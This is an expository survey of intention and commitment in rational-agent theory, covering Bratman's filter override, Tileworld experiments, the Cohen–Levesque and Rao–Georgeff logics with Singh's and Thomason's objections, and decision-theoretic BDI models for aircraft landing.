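| 4a | better spare, easy comparison | no | 5 | 2 | 3 worse |
| 4b | better spare, costly comparison | no | 5 | 20 | 15 better |

The gain is zero in situations 2 and 3 because deliberation would leave the plan unchanged. The paper also includes a situation 5, which covers options that pass the filter and so never need the override.

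Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when an option incompatible with her plans makes her reconsider them, and bold when it doesn't. Cariani (2024), in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, accepts the distinction but would call the bold agent "stubborn", since changing one's plans can take boldness too.

In situation 4b, Rosie is like Bratman going to the play instead of the quartet. She fits a tube that she would have rejected if she had stopped to think, but this is not a flaw in her design.

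### Why no override avoids every bad case

An ideal agent would reconsider exactly when the gain from changing plans outweighs the effort of deliberating. Rosie can't follow that rule directly, because finding out what she would gain means comparing repair with replacement, which is already deliberating. Bratman and colleagues point out that if an override could identify these cases perfectly, the agent could adopt the new option without deliberating whenever the override responded, because that option would always be the right one.

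This does not quite prove that such an override is impossible. In a very simple domain, a quick test might always give the right answer, but then a designer could use the test as the deliberation process and leave out the filter. Cariani concludes that the two-stage design is useful only where deliberation takes a lot of time or computation, and that the override then cannot perfectly predict what deliberation would decide.

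Designers therefore have to balance wasted deliberation against missed opportunities. If tubes are expensive and Rosie's override responds to anything that might save one, she will consider the contrast knob, but she will also waste time deliberating about repairable and worn tubes. A narrower override would avoid some of that waste but might make her ignore the knob. If one tube is usually about as good as another, it makes sense for her to ignore spares, even though she will sometimes miss a better one that she could easily have compared.

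The choice depends on how often each case occurs. With the invented figures, reconsidering gains 55 minutes in situation 1a and loses an average of 12.5 minutes in 1b and 2, if these two are equally common. If *p* is the proportion of tube-saving options that are like the contrast knob, reconsidering all of them saves time on average when 55*p* is greater than 12.5(1 − *p*), which means when *p* is above about 0.19. A designer could therefore reasonably make Rosie reconsider every time even if only one in five of these options were like the knob.

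These sums don't include the effects on coordination, which Bratman also counts when he assesses habits of reconsidering. For example, if a second robot is waiting to collect the old tube for recycling, Rosie's reliability has a value that is missing from the table.

### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

The 1988 paper reports no experiments. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) presents a simulated world for testing the design. An agent moves around a square grid and pushes tiles into holes, going around obstacles. Each hole has a point value, and new holes appear while the agent works. Pollack and Ringuette intended this as an abstract version of a robot delivering messages in an office.

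Their agent could deliberate in either of two ways. The simpler was to choose the hole with the highest score. The other took distance into account, using a formula for a hole's "likely value":

LV(*h*) = score(*h*) / (dist(*a*, *h*) + Σ 2 × dist(*h*, *t*ᵢ))

Here *h* is the hole, *a* is the agent, and the sum covers each tile *t*ᵢ needed to fill the hole. Suppose the agent is heading for a 12-point hole four steps away. The hole needs one tile, which is one step from it, so its likely value is 12 / (4 + 2) = 2. A 20-point hole now appears ten steps away, with the nearest tile five steps from it. The new hole's likely value is 20 / (10 + 10) = 1, so deliberation would favour the original hole.

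The override compared only the scores. It triggered deliberation if the new hole was worth more than the current one by more than *v*, a threshold the experimenters could set. In this example the difference is 8. With *v* at 5, the agent stops, deliberates and keeps its plan, as Rosie does with the worn tube. With *v* at 10, it continues without deliberating, as she does with the inferior spare.

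Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simpler Tileworld and dropped the override. Their agents reconsidered on a schedule. The cautious one did so at every clock tick, another after a fixed number of ticks, and the bold one only after achieving its current intention. According to Cariani, the bold agent did better when the world changed slowly, because it wasted no time reconsidering, but the cautious agent did best when the world changed very fast.

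This comparison depends on how long deliberation takes. If it took no time, a cautious agent would lose nothing by reconsidering before every step. But suppose deliberation takes two ticks and a step takes one. An agent that deliberates once and then walks ten steps needs 12 ticks, while one that deliberates before each step needs 30. If holes last for 20 ticks, the cautious agent will arrive too late, even if it chooses well.

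Pollack, in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, found the original Tileworld unsuitable for studying such drawbacks because it gave agents too little to deliberate about. All their goals were of one type, and they earned the same score for a hole however they filled it. In an enlarged version, agents also had to build stockpiles of tiles and keep themselves supplied with fuel. They could carry several tiles at once, which used more fuel, and they earned extra points for matching a tile's shape to a hole's.

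She then compared 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered before completing its plan, and the least committed always stopped to assess changes it noticed. She ran 51 trials of 80,000 ticks for each of the 154 combinations. A tick is the time an agent takes to move one square.

More committed agents tended to score higher, but beyond a certain point extra commitment brought no improvement. The advantage of the most committed agent over the least committed one was small in a slow world, grew as the world sped up, and then shrank. Pollack tested each difference with a *t* statistic, which measures a difference in averages relative to the variation between trials. The statistic was 1.12 at the slowest rate of change, peaked at 7.00 at a rate of 20, and fell to 0.71 at the fastest rate of 60. The difference was statistically significant at every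 rate except the slowest and the fastest.

Her explanation is that in a slow world, few new options appear and there is usually time to consider them, so ignoring them saves little. As the pace increases, there are more options and less time for each, so commitment becomes more valuable. But the agent also completes a smaller share of its possible tasks, so ignoring a good opportunity does more harm. At the fastest rate, both agents failed at almost everything, so their results differed little.

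This does not fully agree with Pollack's earlier result, in which the committed agent never did worse on average, even in the fastest world. The reason may be that Kinny and Georgeff's bold agent finished its current task whatever happened, whereas Pollack's had an override, so it could be strongly committed and still respond to an exceptional option. Rates of change in two different simulations are also hard to compare, and Pollack's fastest world may have been less extreme than theirs.

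The experiments give designers a reason to make a program treat intentions differently from desires, but they do not show that intentions are a separate kind of mental state. Cariani argues that for AI it hardly matters whether intentions ultimately consist of beliefs and desires, so long as intentions and desires play different roles in the program.

### A cheap test for reconsidering

Comparing scores works in Tileworld but doesn't help Rosie, who doesn't earn points. It can also fail in a slightly different game. Suppose an agent has 95 points, wants to reach 100 as quickly as possible, and is walking towards a distant 10-point hole when a 5-point hole appears beside the agent. Filling the new hole would finish the game sooner, but it wouldn't trigger an override that requires a higher score.

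The obvious fix is to compare how desirable the two options are overall. Cariani objects that this takes nearly as much work as deliberation, which consists largely of working out how desirable each option is.

Other researchers make the agent decide whether deliberating is worthwhile. In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, Schut and Wooldridge let an agent choose its own reconsideration policy while it is running, whereas earlier designers fixed one in advance. In one Tileworld version that Cariani discusses, the agent divides its average distance from all the squares on the board by the estimated number of new holes since it last deliberated. It carries on if the result is greater than its distance from the hole it intends to fill. With an average distance of 8 and an intended hole 6 steps away, one new hole gives 8 and the agent continues, but two give 4 and it reconsiders. Cariani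 doubts that these numbers are good estimates of what deliberation is worth, since they don't account for how valuable or how close the new holes are. He also sees little reason to call the comparison reasoning about reasoning, because the agent is only running a simple test on its surroundings.

His own proposal keeps the test simple and makes it more general. What makes an option desirable is usually a mixture of factors, such as price, distance and quality, and an agent can check some of them at almost no cost. He calls these "known determinants" of desirability. The agent should reconsider if an incompatible option beats its current intention by a large enough margin on at least one of them:

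*d*ᵢ(alternative) − *d*ᵢ(current intention) > τᵢ

Here *d*ᵢ is the option's value on one factor and τᵢ is the margin required for that factor. The score test in Tileworld is a special case, with points as the factor and *v* as the margin. The agent in the race to 100 can use "gets me to 100" as a further factor.

The proposal gives mixed results on Rosie's six cases. Suppose she can look up the price of parts instantly. Turning up the contrast saves the whole price of a tube, so she correctly reconsiders. But repairing the old tube saves about as much, so she also reconsiders in situations 1b and 2, and no margin on price could separate these cases from the contrast knob. Adding working time as another factor doesn't help, because an option needs to do well on only one factor. If she used working time alone, she would reconsider for the knob but not for the repair, but she would also ignore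 a slow repair that saved an exceptionally expensive tube.

Even if the worn tube's age is printed on a label, this drawback can't stop her from reconsidering, because the rule tests only for advantages. A designer could combine price and age into one factor, such as cost per year of expected service. But the more considerations a factor combines, the closer the test comes to the deliberation it was meant to avoid.

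The rule does better with the spares. If the tubes differ only slightly in price and quality, Rosie fits the one she brought, which is right in situations 3 and 4b and wrong in 4a. The same two tubes could be available in 4a and 4b, which differ in how much time she can spare to compare them. To distinguish these situations, she would need smaller margins when she has more time. Cariani mentions adjustments of this kind for the overall-desirability test but does not develop them.

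His formal version also compares an option only with the agent's present answer to the same question. The knob and the new tube are both answers to "How shall I fix this display?" If Rosie smells smoke, raising the alarm answers a different question, so it would not trigger the override. Cariani expects ordinary deliberation to take up new questions as they become relevant, but in his formal sketch it considers only options that help carry out existing intentions. A designer would have to add a broader question, such as "What shall I do now?", or handle emergencies separately. Cariani has not yet tested the rule in a simulation, and he calls for experiments comparing it with its rivals in Tileworld and elsewhere.

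## Intention in logic: the dentist's patient and two rival definitions

A Tileworld agent's intention is the hole it is heading for, so its designers never had to define intention in general. Other researchers wanted a definition precise enough to prove things about how an agent with certain beliefs and goals will behave. Two puzzles show why such a definition is hard to write.

A patient intends to have a tooth filled and believes that fillings always hurt. She does not intend the pain, and would be glad if the dentist could prevent it. But if she believes that she will have a filling and that fillings always hurt, she should also believe that she will be in pain. If the same rule applied to intention, she would also intend the pain. Wooldridge and colleagues call this the side-effect or "package deal" problem. Strategic Bomber, who foresees deaths he does not intend, is another case.

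The other puzzle comes from a 1982 paper by the computer scientist Drew McDermott. Thomason (2016) retells it in *The Little Nell Problem*. A villain has tied Little Nell to a railway track and a train is coming. Dudley Doright has time to save her and forms the intention to do so. He is confident that he will do what he intends, so he now believes that Nell will be rescued. But there is no point in intending to bring about something that will happen anyway, so he drops the intention, and the train kills Nell.

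Each of Dudley's steps resembles sensible reasoning. People benefit from believing that their intentions will succeed. Someone who intends to spend August in London, for example, can rely on being there when she books a play at the Globe. People are also right to drop an intention that has become unnecessary, as in Thomason's example, where Alex intends to buy beer for the weekend and then learns that a friend is bringing some.

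### A goal that persists

*Intention is choice with commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) defines intention in terms of belief, goals and time. According to a 1994 survey of agent theories, on the page titled *Cohen and Levesque*, they took seven requirements from Bratman. Three are the roles he gave intentions in reasoning and action. Three more concern the agent's beliefs: she should believe that she can succeed, should not believe that she will fail, and in some circumstances should believe that she will succeed. The seventh is that she need not intend every side effect she expects.

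The formulas below follow *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, 2007), which uses CHOOSE for what Cohen and Levesque call having a goal. In both versions, a possible world is a single line of events running from the past into the future. An agent *x* believes φ, written (BEL x φ), if φ is true in every world she regards as possible. She chooses φ, written (CHOOSE x φ), if φ is true in every world she has selected as a goal. A condition called realism requires her to regard every selected world as possible.

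Under realism, the patient can't choose what she believes can't happen, but she must choose whatever she believes is inevitable. If she is certain that the sun will rise tomorrow, it rises in all the worlds she regards as possible, and therefore in all the worlds she has selected. This sense of "choose" is too weak for intention.

An achievement goal is a goal to bring about something that is not yet true. (LATER φ) means that φ is false now but will be true at some time. An agent has φ as an achievement goal, written (A-GOAL x φ), if she chooses (LATER φ) and believes that φ is false now.

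A persistent goal adds a condition on giving it up:

(P-GOAL x φ) ≡ (A-GOAL x φ) ∧ [BEFORE ((BEL x φ) ∨ (BEL x □¬φ)) ¬(CHOOSE x (LATER φ))]

Here ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not" and □ means "always". In words, the patient has a persistent goal of having her tooth filled if she chooses that it will be filled, believes it isn't filled yet, and will not stop choosing it before she believes either that it is filled or that it never will be.

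An intention to do something is a persistent goal of a special kind:

(INTEND₁ x a) ≡ (P-GOAL x (DONE x (BEL x (HAPPENS a))?; a))

The question mark tests whether something is true at that moment, and the semicolon means "and then". An agent who intends *a* is therefore committed to having done *a* immediately after believing that she was about to do it. Cohen and Levesque's longer definition, for intending that something be the case, also requires the agent to accept in advance that this particular action will bring it about. They use it to handle a story by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. A man driving to kill his uncle is so upset by the thought of what he is about to do that he hits and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The death did not come about in the way his intention required.

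Under this definition, Dudley keeps heading for the railway line. Even if he believes that he will rescue Nell, he can drop the goal only when he believes that he has rescued her or that he never will.

Thomason accepts that this works if Nell can only be rescued once, but he thinks it makes agents too stubborn. Unless they believe the goal is achieved or impossible, they can't drop it when a better opportunity comes up, a more important goal gets in the way, or the reason for wanting the result disappears. In another version of Cohen and Levesque's definition, an agent holds an intention relative to some reason and may drop it when she no longer believes that the reason holds. Thomason does not count this among their ways of dropping an intention, but it meets part of his objection. Cohen and Levesque also prove that an agent can't intend to achieve something if he believes that someone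 else will achieve it and that it can only be achieved once. If Dudley learned that a colleague was about to free Nell, he would have to give up his own plan. If Alex learned that someone else was about to supply the beer, he would have to give up his plan only if he thought nobody could supply it a second time.

The definition also gives the right answer about the patient, at least in some cases. Suppose that on Monday she makes an appointment, believing the filling is certain to hurt. Realism then requires her to choose the pain as well. On Wednesday she hears of an anaesthetic that often works, so she now considers some painless futures possible and includes them among those she chooses. She has stopped choosing the pain without believing that she has already felt it or that she never will. The pain was therefore not a persistent goal, and she did not intend it.

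But suppose she hears nothing on Wednesday, has the filling and feels the pain. She has then chosen the pain continuously from Monday until she believed it had arrived, as a persistent goal requires. Rao and Georgeff point out that agents in this theory avoid intending a side effect only if they will at some time stop believing that it follows. Whether the patient intends the pain on Monday therefore depends on what someone tells her two days later, which can't be right. Creel and colleagues, who defend the general approach, concede that it avoids unwanted side effects "for the wrong reasons".

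### Singh's objections and the 2007 amendment

The computer scientist Munindar Singh objected to the idea of commitment as persistence as well as to the details. In *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality* (1991), Singh imagines Joe, who intends to go to Mars and then realises that he doesn't want to endure the training. Joe should be free to change his mind, but he believes neither that he has been to Mars nor that he will never go. Making his intention relative to a reason doesn't help, because his reason was to go down in history as a pioneer of space travel, and he still wants that.

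The obvious repair is to let agents drop intentions that have become too burdensome. Singh argues that this leads to the rule "intend something as long as it is useful to do so", which is true but uninformative. If an agent works out at every moment what is best for him, he has no use for intentions. This objection is strong against the repaired theory but weaker against the original, because checking whether a goal is achieved or impossible may take far less thought than working out whether it is still worth pursuing.

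Singh instead gives commitment a size. When an agent adopts an intention, he sets his commitment equal to the benefit he expects from it, and he reconsiders only after spending well over that amount or running out of methods that are safe and use few enough resources. Suppose you have to be at the airport by six. If no taxi stops, you might walk to a busier street, hire a car or ring a friend, but you should reconsider before you hijack a bus. An agent still either has an intention or doesn't, and the size of his commitment determines how much effort he makes before reconsidering. Like Rosie's filter override, this limits how often an agent deliberates.

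In 1992 Singh raised three technical objections, which Creel and colleagues report and try to answer. The most serious is that agents can succeed by persistence alone. Cohen and Levesque assume that nobody keeps a goal forever, and from this they can derive success as follows:

1. Dudley has the persistent goal that Nell is safe.
2. He will eventually drop it, because nobody keeps a goal forever.
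3. He can't drop it before he believes that she is safe or never will be.
4. He does not come to believe that she never will be.
5. He will therefore come to believe that she is safe.
6. His beliefs about whether she is safe are always true, so she will be safe.

The argument is valid, but nothing in it requires Dudley to leave the house. If he stayed at home, he would presumably hear about the train, which would make step 4 false. Singh objects that the argument leaves out what actually saves people. In a chapter of his later book, *Combining Intentions and Know-How*, he writes that "fanaticism is no cure for incompetence." A man who intends to swim across a river won't get across if he walks away from the bank, or if the only way he knows to cross a river is by bridge. In Singh's theory, an agent succeeds because he intends something, knows how to achieve it and acts on that knowledge.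 This holds only in normal conditions, since someone who knows how to drive to work may find that a bridge has collapsed.

Another objection is that, under this definition, nobody can intentionally do the same thing twice in a row, because a persistent goal is always for something the agent believes to be false. A lumberjack who has just swung his axe on purpose knows that he has just done it, so he can't have that as his goal. The third objection is that the definition requires an agent to know the whole sequence of actions before she starts, which is a problem for people with several intentions. If the patient plans to visit the dentist and buy a present on the same trip, and decides which to do first when she sees the queue, the definition implies that she can't fulfil either intention.

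Creel and colleagues answer the last objection by dividing intention in two. A weak intention is a commitment to bring something about, with or without a plan for doing so. A strong intention adds a plan that the agent is carrying out now and believes will work:

(INTEND′₂ x p) ≡ ∃e, (WEAK-INTEND₂ x p) ∧ (BEL x (HAPPENS x e; p?))

The symbol ∃e means "there is a sequence of actions *e*". On Monday the patient needs only weak intentions to have the filling and buy the present, so she can leave open which she does first.

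The amendment handles repeated actions by tying each one to an outcome. The lumberjack wants each swing to deepen the cut, so his goal is different each time. Creel and colleagues conclude that nobody should intend an action for its own sake. This conclusion fits the lumberjack better than a child jumping up and down for fun, although one could perhaps describe the outcome of the child's second jump as having jumped twice.

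They deal with Dudley's idleness by adding an assumption of "no infinite deferral". Anyone with a commitment must eventually form a strong intention to fulfil it, unless he first comes to believe that it is impossible. Dudley must therefore at some point carry out a plan he believes will succeed, and if he is right, Nell survives because of what he does. This is an improvement, but it requires him to be certain, because an agent with a strong intention allows for no future in which he fails. Bratman's video-game player, who aims carefully at a target he doubts he can hit, could never form such an intention. Chisholm's nephew also poses some difficulty again, because the accident on the road fulfils his weak intention.

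The amendment does not solve the side-effect problem, as Creel and colleagues acknowledge. Weak intentions are still persistent goals, and under realism, the patient still chooses everything she thinks is inevitable.

### Worlds with branches

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, treat intention as a basic state with the same standing as belief and goals, rather than defining it in other terms. They also model each world as a branching time tree instead of a single line of events. Each tree has one past and many possible futures. The branches within a tree represent the agent's choices, and multiple trees represent her uncertainty about the world.

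Two new operators describe these branches. A statement is "optional" if it is true on at least one branch from the present, and "inevitable" if it is true on all of them. If ◇ means "eventually" and *f* means "the tooth is filled", then optional(◇f) means that at least one course of action open to the patient leads to a filling, and inevitable(◇f) means that all of them do.

Rao and Georgeff use separate branch labels for successful and failed actions, because a thief who tries to rob a bank and fails leaves the world in a different state from one who never tries. An agent who intends a simple action will attempt it, but whether she succeeds depends on her environment.

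The patient has three sets of worlds, one each for belief, goals and intention. She believes, has as a goal or intends whatever is true in every world of the corresponding set. Instead of realism, Rao and Georgeff require "strong realism". Each belief world must contain a goal world as a sub-world, which is the same tree with some branches removed and nothing else changed. Each goal world must contain an intention world in the same way. The patient thus starts with what she could do, narrows that to the futures she wants, and then to those she has committed herself to.

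The condition requires every belief world to have a goal world inside it, but the patient may have goal worlds that are not inside any belief world. In the following example, based on Rao and Georgeff's, she can go to either of two dentists or stay at home.

| World | Branches | Filling on every branch? | Pain on every branch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief world *b*₁ | dentist A: filling and pain; dentist B: filling and pain; home: neither | no | no |
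| Goal world *g*₁, inside *b*₁ | dentist A: filling and pain; dentist B: filling and pain | yes | yes |
| Intention world *i*₁, inside *g*₁ | dentist A: filling and pain | yes | yes |
| Goal world *g*₂, inside no belief world | dentist A: filling, no pain; dentist B: filling, no pain | yes | no |
| Intention world *i*₂, inside *g*₂ | dentist A: filling, no pain | yes | no |

The only belief world is *b*₁, and none of its branches has a filling without pain. The patient therefore believes that a filling always hurts. The filling is a goal because it happens on every branch of both *g*₁ and *g*₂, and she intends it because it happens in both *i*₁ and *i*₂. The pain is missing from *g*₂ and *i*₂, so she neither has it as a goal nor intends it. She can still act on her belief about the pain, for instance by bringing a strong painkiller.

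This works however firmly she holds the belief and however long she keeps it, so Wednesday's news makes no difference. But the example succeeds only because it includes *g*₂, a world with a painless filling, which the patient considers impossible. Rao and Georgeff prove only that an agent *may* have such a world. Without it, the same patient with the same beliefs would intend the pain. The logic can therefore represent the difference between the two patients but does not explain it. Bratman's three roles explain more of it. The patient looks for a dentist but not for ways to be hurt, and she would accept an anaesthetic but not an offer to leave the tooth alone.

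Branches also change Dudley's problem. If he intends to save Nell, strong realism requires him to believe only that some branch leads to her rescue, not that every branch does. He can still see that she may die on a branch where he cooks breakfast, so he has no belief that makes the rescue seem unnecessary.

In 1985, Andrew Haas had made the related proposal that Dudley's reason for acting is that Nell *might* be killed. Thomason objects that possibilities are too common to serve as reasons. Alex knows that his friend might forget the beer, yet he is right to stop planning to buy it. And if the villain tosses a coin to decide between the railway and the river, Haas's proposal would give Dudley reason to adopt two conflicting goals. Rao and Georgeff avoid this objection because they don't derive intentions from possibilities. But their account doesn't justify booking theatre tickets for London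 in August, since believing that some branch leads there is not enough.

### Blind, single-minded and open-minded agents

So far the trees only relate an agent's states at one time. Rao and Georgeff treat persistence separately, as a rule that different kinds of agent can follow in different ways. They give three such commitment strategies:

- Blind: INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) → inevitable (INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U BEL(φ))
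- Single-minded: INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) → inevitable (INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ)))
- Open-minded: INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) → inevitable (INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ)))

The letter U means "until". A blind agent keeps an intention until she believes she has achieved it. A single-minded agent may also drop it when she stops believing it is possible, and an open-minded agent may also drop it when it is no longer one of her goals.

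Suppose three patients each intend on Monday to have a tooth filled, and each goes through the same week.

| Event | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday: the dentist doubles his price | keeps the intention | keeps the intention | gives up the goal and the intention |
| Wednesday: she falls off her bicycle and loses the tooth | keeps the intention | stops believing a filling is possible and drops the intention | has already dropped it |
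| Friday: a receptionist misreads a file and tells her the tooth is filled | believes it and drops the intention | has already dropped it | has already dropped it |

Strong realism allows the blind patient to intend a filling only while she believes a filling is possible. To keep her intention from Wednesday to Friday, she must go on believing that the dentist can fill a tooth she has lost. Her commitment forces her to ignore evidence, which no theory of good planning should recommend.

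Rao and Georgeff also assume that no agent keeps an intention forever, and prove that a blindly committed agent will therefore always come to believe she has succeeded. If her beliefs are also always true, she will succeed. But no patient with true beliefs could be blindly committed through this week, because the tooth is gone.

In *Combining Intentions and Know-How*, Singh makes the same complaint about this result as about Cohen and Levesque's. Rao and Georgeff notice the problem themselves, which is that their first proofs don't depend on whether the agent ever acts on her intentions. They add a theorem that a single-minded agent will also come to believe she has succeeded if she only does things she intends to do and doesn't lose the relevant beliefs as she acts. The premises now cover how she acts, but they don't require each action to be a step towards the goal, so Dudley could intentionally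 cook breakfast first.

Agents can also mix strategies. Rao and Georgeff are particularly interested in an agent who is open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. Such a patient could decide against the filling, but she would not reconsider her choice of dentist A while she still wanted it. Singh holds that a rational agent should never be more committed to his means than to his ends. His rule seems right if the patient would still go to dentist A after giving up the filling. The mixed strategy is easier to defend as a way to avoid comparing dentists again while she still wants the filling.

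None of the three strategies handles Alex's case. Suppose he intends that there should be beer in the house at the weekend. After his friend's offer, there still isn't any, he believes that there can be, and he still wants some, so even an open-minded Alex would have to keep the intention.

Thomason bases the missing rule on McDermott's idea that the solution had to involve the word "unless", as in "Nell will die unless Dudley saves her." A rule telling Dudley to drop his intention if Nell would survive without his doing anything would be too vague, because he will be doing something, such as making breakfast. The rule also can't be about a single plan. Suppose there are two routes to the railway line and Dudley chooses the first. If he didn't take it, he would take the second and Nell would still survive, but that is no reason to stay at home. Thomason therefore considers all the agent's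 plans for reaching the goal. An agent should abandon an intention if he believes that the goal would come about even if he acted on none of them.

Under this rule Alex can stop worrying about beer and Dudley has to hurry. McDermott doubted that anyone could program such a condition, but Thomason thinks that a planning agent usually has what it needs to check it. Before he heard about Nell, Dudley meant to make breakfast, wash the dishes and read a novel. He only has to ask whether she would survive if he carried on with those plans.

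The rule gives no stable answer when two rescuers rely on each other. Suppose Dudley and his colleague Dick Daring each promise to save Nell if the other doesn't, and they can't talk again. If each relies on the other's promise, neither goes. If each expects the other to stay at home for that reason, both go, but if each foresees that too, both stay at home again. Thomason doesn't count this against his rule, since common sense has no clear answer either.

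### What the logics keep of Bratman's theory

Both logics capture strong consistency well: in each, the patient can't intend two things that she believes to be incompatible. If she intends to have a filling and to attend a meeting, then in Cohen and Levesque's theory both happen in every world she has selected, and she must regard each of those worlds as possible. In Rao and Georgeff's, every belief world must have a branch where both happen.

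But these logics turn Bratman's norm of consistency among intentions into a law. Bratman would call someone irrational for planning to be in two places at noon, but in these logics such a person cannot exist. They are therefore better suited to specifying a machine than to describing people, who do sometimes promise the same evening to two friends.

Rao and Georgeff are closer to Bratman in treating intention as a separate state. Cohen and Levesque define it in terms of other states, but their definition isn't quite the reduction that Bratman argued against. A goal in their theory is already a selection among futures, so it includes some of the settling that Bratman thought desire could not do. Their definition adds persistence, which Rao and Georgeff leave to the commitment strategy.

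The theories handle partial plans less well. Rao and Georgeff allow for actions that an agent has not yet broken down into steps, and Creel and colleagues' weak intentions leave the means open. But in Rao and Georgeff's logic, an intention is only something true in a set of worlds. If the patient intends to visit dentist A and to have a filling, that description doesn't record that the visit is *for* the filling, so it gives her no reason to look for another dentist if A retires. Cohen and Levesque can make one intention depend on another, which lets her drop the visit if she gives up the filling. Neither theory explains how she would fill the gap in her plan, which IRMA's means-end reasoner does. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that they deal only with keeping intentions and leave forming and reconsidering them for later.

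The largest omission is the time and effort that thinking takes. In both logics an agent believes every logical consequence of her beliefs, a feature called logical omniscience. If the patient knows the rules of arithmetic, she also knows every theorem that follows from them. Rao and Georgeff's system extends this to intention, so she intends every logical truth, including that it will either rain on Friday or not. If she intends to have her tooth filled, she also intends that either the tooth is filled or the dentist is left-handed, because the second statement follows from the first.

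The assumption behind these silly examples removes one of Bratman's two reasons for having intentions, that deliberation takes time. An agent who knows all the consequences of her beliefs would gain much less from a plan, although she might still need one to coordinate with other people.

Rao and Georgeff mention a partial remedy from the logician Brian Chellas, whose models don't require an agent to believe or intend everything that follows from her other beliefs or intentions, but they kept the traditional rules. Without those rules, conflicts between an agent's plans would be harder to detect. The patient could intend to be at the dentist's at noon and intend to be at a meeting at noon without intending to be at both.

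## Landing aircraft: from probabilities and payoffs to plans

An air traffic controller has to judge how likely a headwind is and how bad a late arrival would be, and must decide before the aircraft reach the airport. The logics of intention have no numerical probabilities or payoffs, and they assume that agents reason instantly. In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff start from decision theory, which has both, and work towards a program that can decide in time. Their main example is OASIS, a system for managing arrivals that was on trial at Sydney airport when they wrote the paper in 1995.

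### From a decision tree to three sets of worlds

Decision theorists draw a choice as a tree. The agent selects an action at each decision node, and the environment determines something outside the agent's control at each chance node. Each path ends in a payoff, a number that measures how good the outcome is.

Suppose a program has to choose a fast or a slow approach for an aircraft before it can determine whether the aircraft will meet light wind or a headwind. The figures in this example are invented.

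| Approach | Payoff in light wind (probability 0.6) | Payoff in headwind (probability 0.4) | Expected payoff | Worst payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 2 | 6.8 | 2 |
| Slow | 6 | 7 | 6.4 | 6 |

The expected payoff is the average of the possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. It is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 for the fast approach and 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 7 = 6.4 for the slow one.

Rao and Georgeff (2013), in *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, a 1991 conference paper that went online in 2013, show how to turn such a tree into a BDI model:

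1. Make a copy of the tree for each state of the environment, and delete the chance node. In the light-wind copy, fast leads to 10 and slow to 6. In the headwind copy, fast leads to 2 and slow to 7. The only forks left in each copy are the program's own choices.
2. Treat the copies as belief worlds, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If there are several chance nodes, multiply the probabilities. For example, if the runway also had an independent 0.1 chance of closing, there would be four worlds, and the one with a light wind and an open runway would have a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.
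3. Attach the payoffs to the paths to get the desire worlds. These can leave out options that the agent believes it has but does not want to pursue.
4. Apply a deliberation function, which is a rule for choosing among paths. Keep only the chosen paths, and the result is the intention worlds.

The deliberation function has to evaluate all the worlds together. If it picked the best path in each world separately, the program would intend to fly fast in a light wind and slowly in a headwind, which it can't do without knowing the wind. If the function maximises expected payoff, both intention worlds contain only the fast approach, even though slow would be better in the headwind world. If it uses maximin, which picks the option with the highest worst payoff, both contain only the slow approach, because its worst payoff is 6 and the fast approach's is 2.

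An agent that will learn more before it acts can form a conditional intention. In Rao and Georgeff's example, Phil, a politician, has a safe seat in the House of Representatives, worth 200 to him. He could stand for the Senate instead, where winning is worth 300 and losing 100, so standing for the Senate has the higher expected payoff only if he is more likely to win than lose. He can also hold an opinion poll before choosing. If he maximises expected payoff, he intends to hold the poll, then stand for the Senate if most people approve and for the House if they don't. Under maximin, he intends to stand for the House whatever the poll result, since he could still lose the Senate race after a favourable one.

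A wind report before the choice would help the program in the same way. The program could then intend to fly fast if the wind is light and slowly otherwise, with an expected payoff of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 7 = 8.8.

### When the odds change

Suppose no such report is available in time, so the program chooses the fast approach. A new forecast then gives each wind a probability of 0.5. The expected payoff is now 6.0 for fast and 6.5 for slow, so a program that recalculated would switch to slow. A single-minded program keeps the fast approach because it still believes it can land the aircraft as planned.

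Keeping the plan lowers the average payoff by 0.5. If the headwind comes, the single-minded program gets 2 instead of 7, and if the wind is light, it gets 10 instead of 6. In return, it saves the time of recalculating and avoids giving the pilot new instructions. Recalculating would change the decision only if the probability of a light wind fell below 5/9, or about 0.56, so a program that recalculated after every forecast would often keep the same plan.

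This work is trivial with two speeds and two winds. But ten aircraft can land in 3,628,800 different orders, and the wind may change while a program is comparing them.

Rao and Georgeff argue from this that a system needs three components. It needs beliefs because no single reading shows the whole wind field, so it has to store what it has learnt. It needs desires, or at least some way to work out its priorities, because it has to compare outcomes. Under decision theory, as they describe it, the system would choose again whenever something changed, while a conventional program would carry on to the end regardless. They want something between the two, so the system also has to store the course of action it last chose, which they call its intentions.

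The argument assumes that the system can instantly detect changes that might matter. Rosie's designers could not assume this, since it is hard to find a test for when to reconsider that takes little computation. The argument also supports something weaker than Bratman's theory, because a stored choice need not guide any further reasoning. In the 1991 paper, intentions do guide further reasoning, but they do so before the calculation starts, when someone draws the tree. If Phil already intended to stand for the Senate, his tree would have no branch for the House.

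In the version of the logic without numbers, the new forecast makes no difference, because both winds remain possible when their probabilities change from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.5 each.

### The interpreter

Rao and Georgeff then describe a program that repeats the same cycle for as long as it runs. In simplified form:

```
set up beliefs, desires and intentions
repeat
    options := possible responses to the events in the queue
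    chosen  := deliberate(options)
    add chosen to intentions
    if an intention calls for an action now, perform it
    add new outside events to the queue
    drop desires and intentions that have succeeded
    drop desires and intentions that have become impossible
end repeat
```

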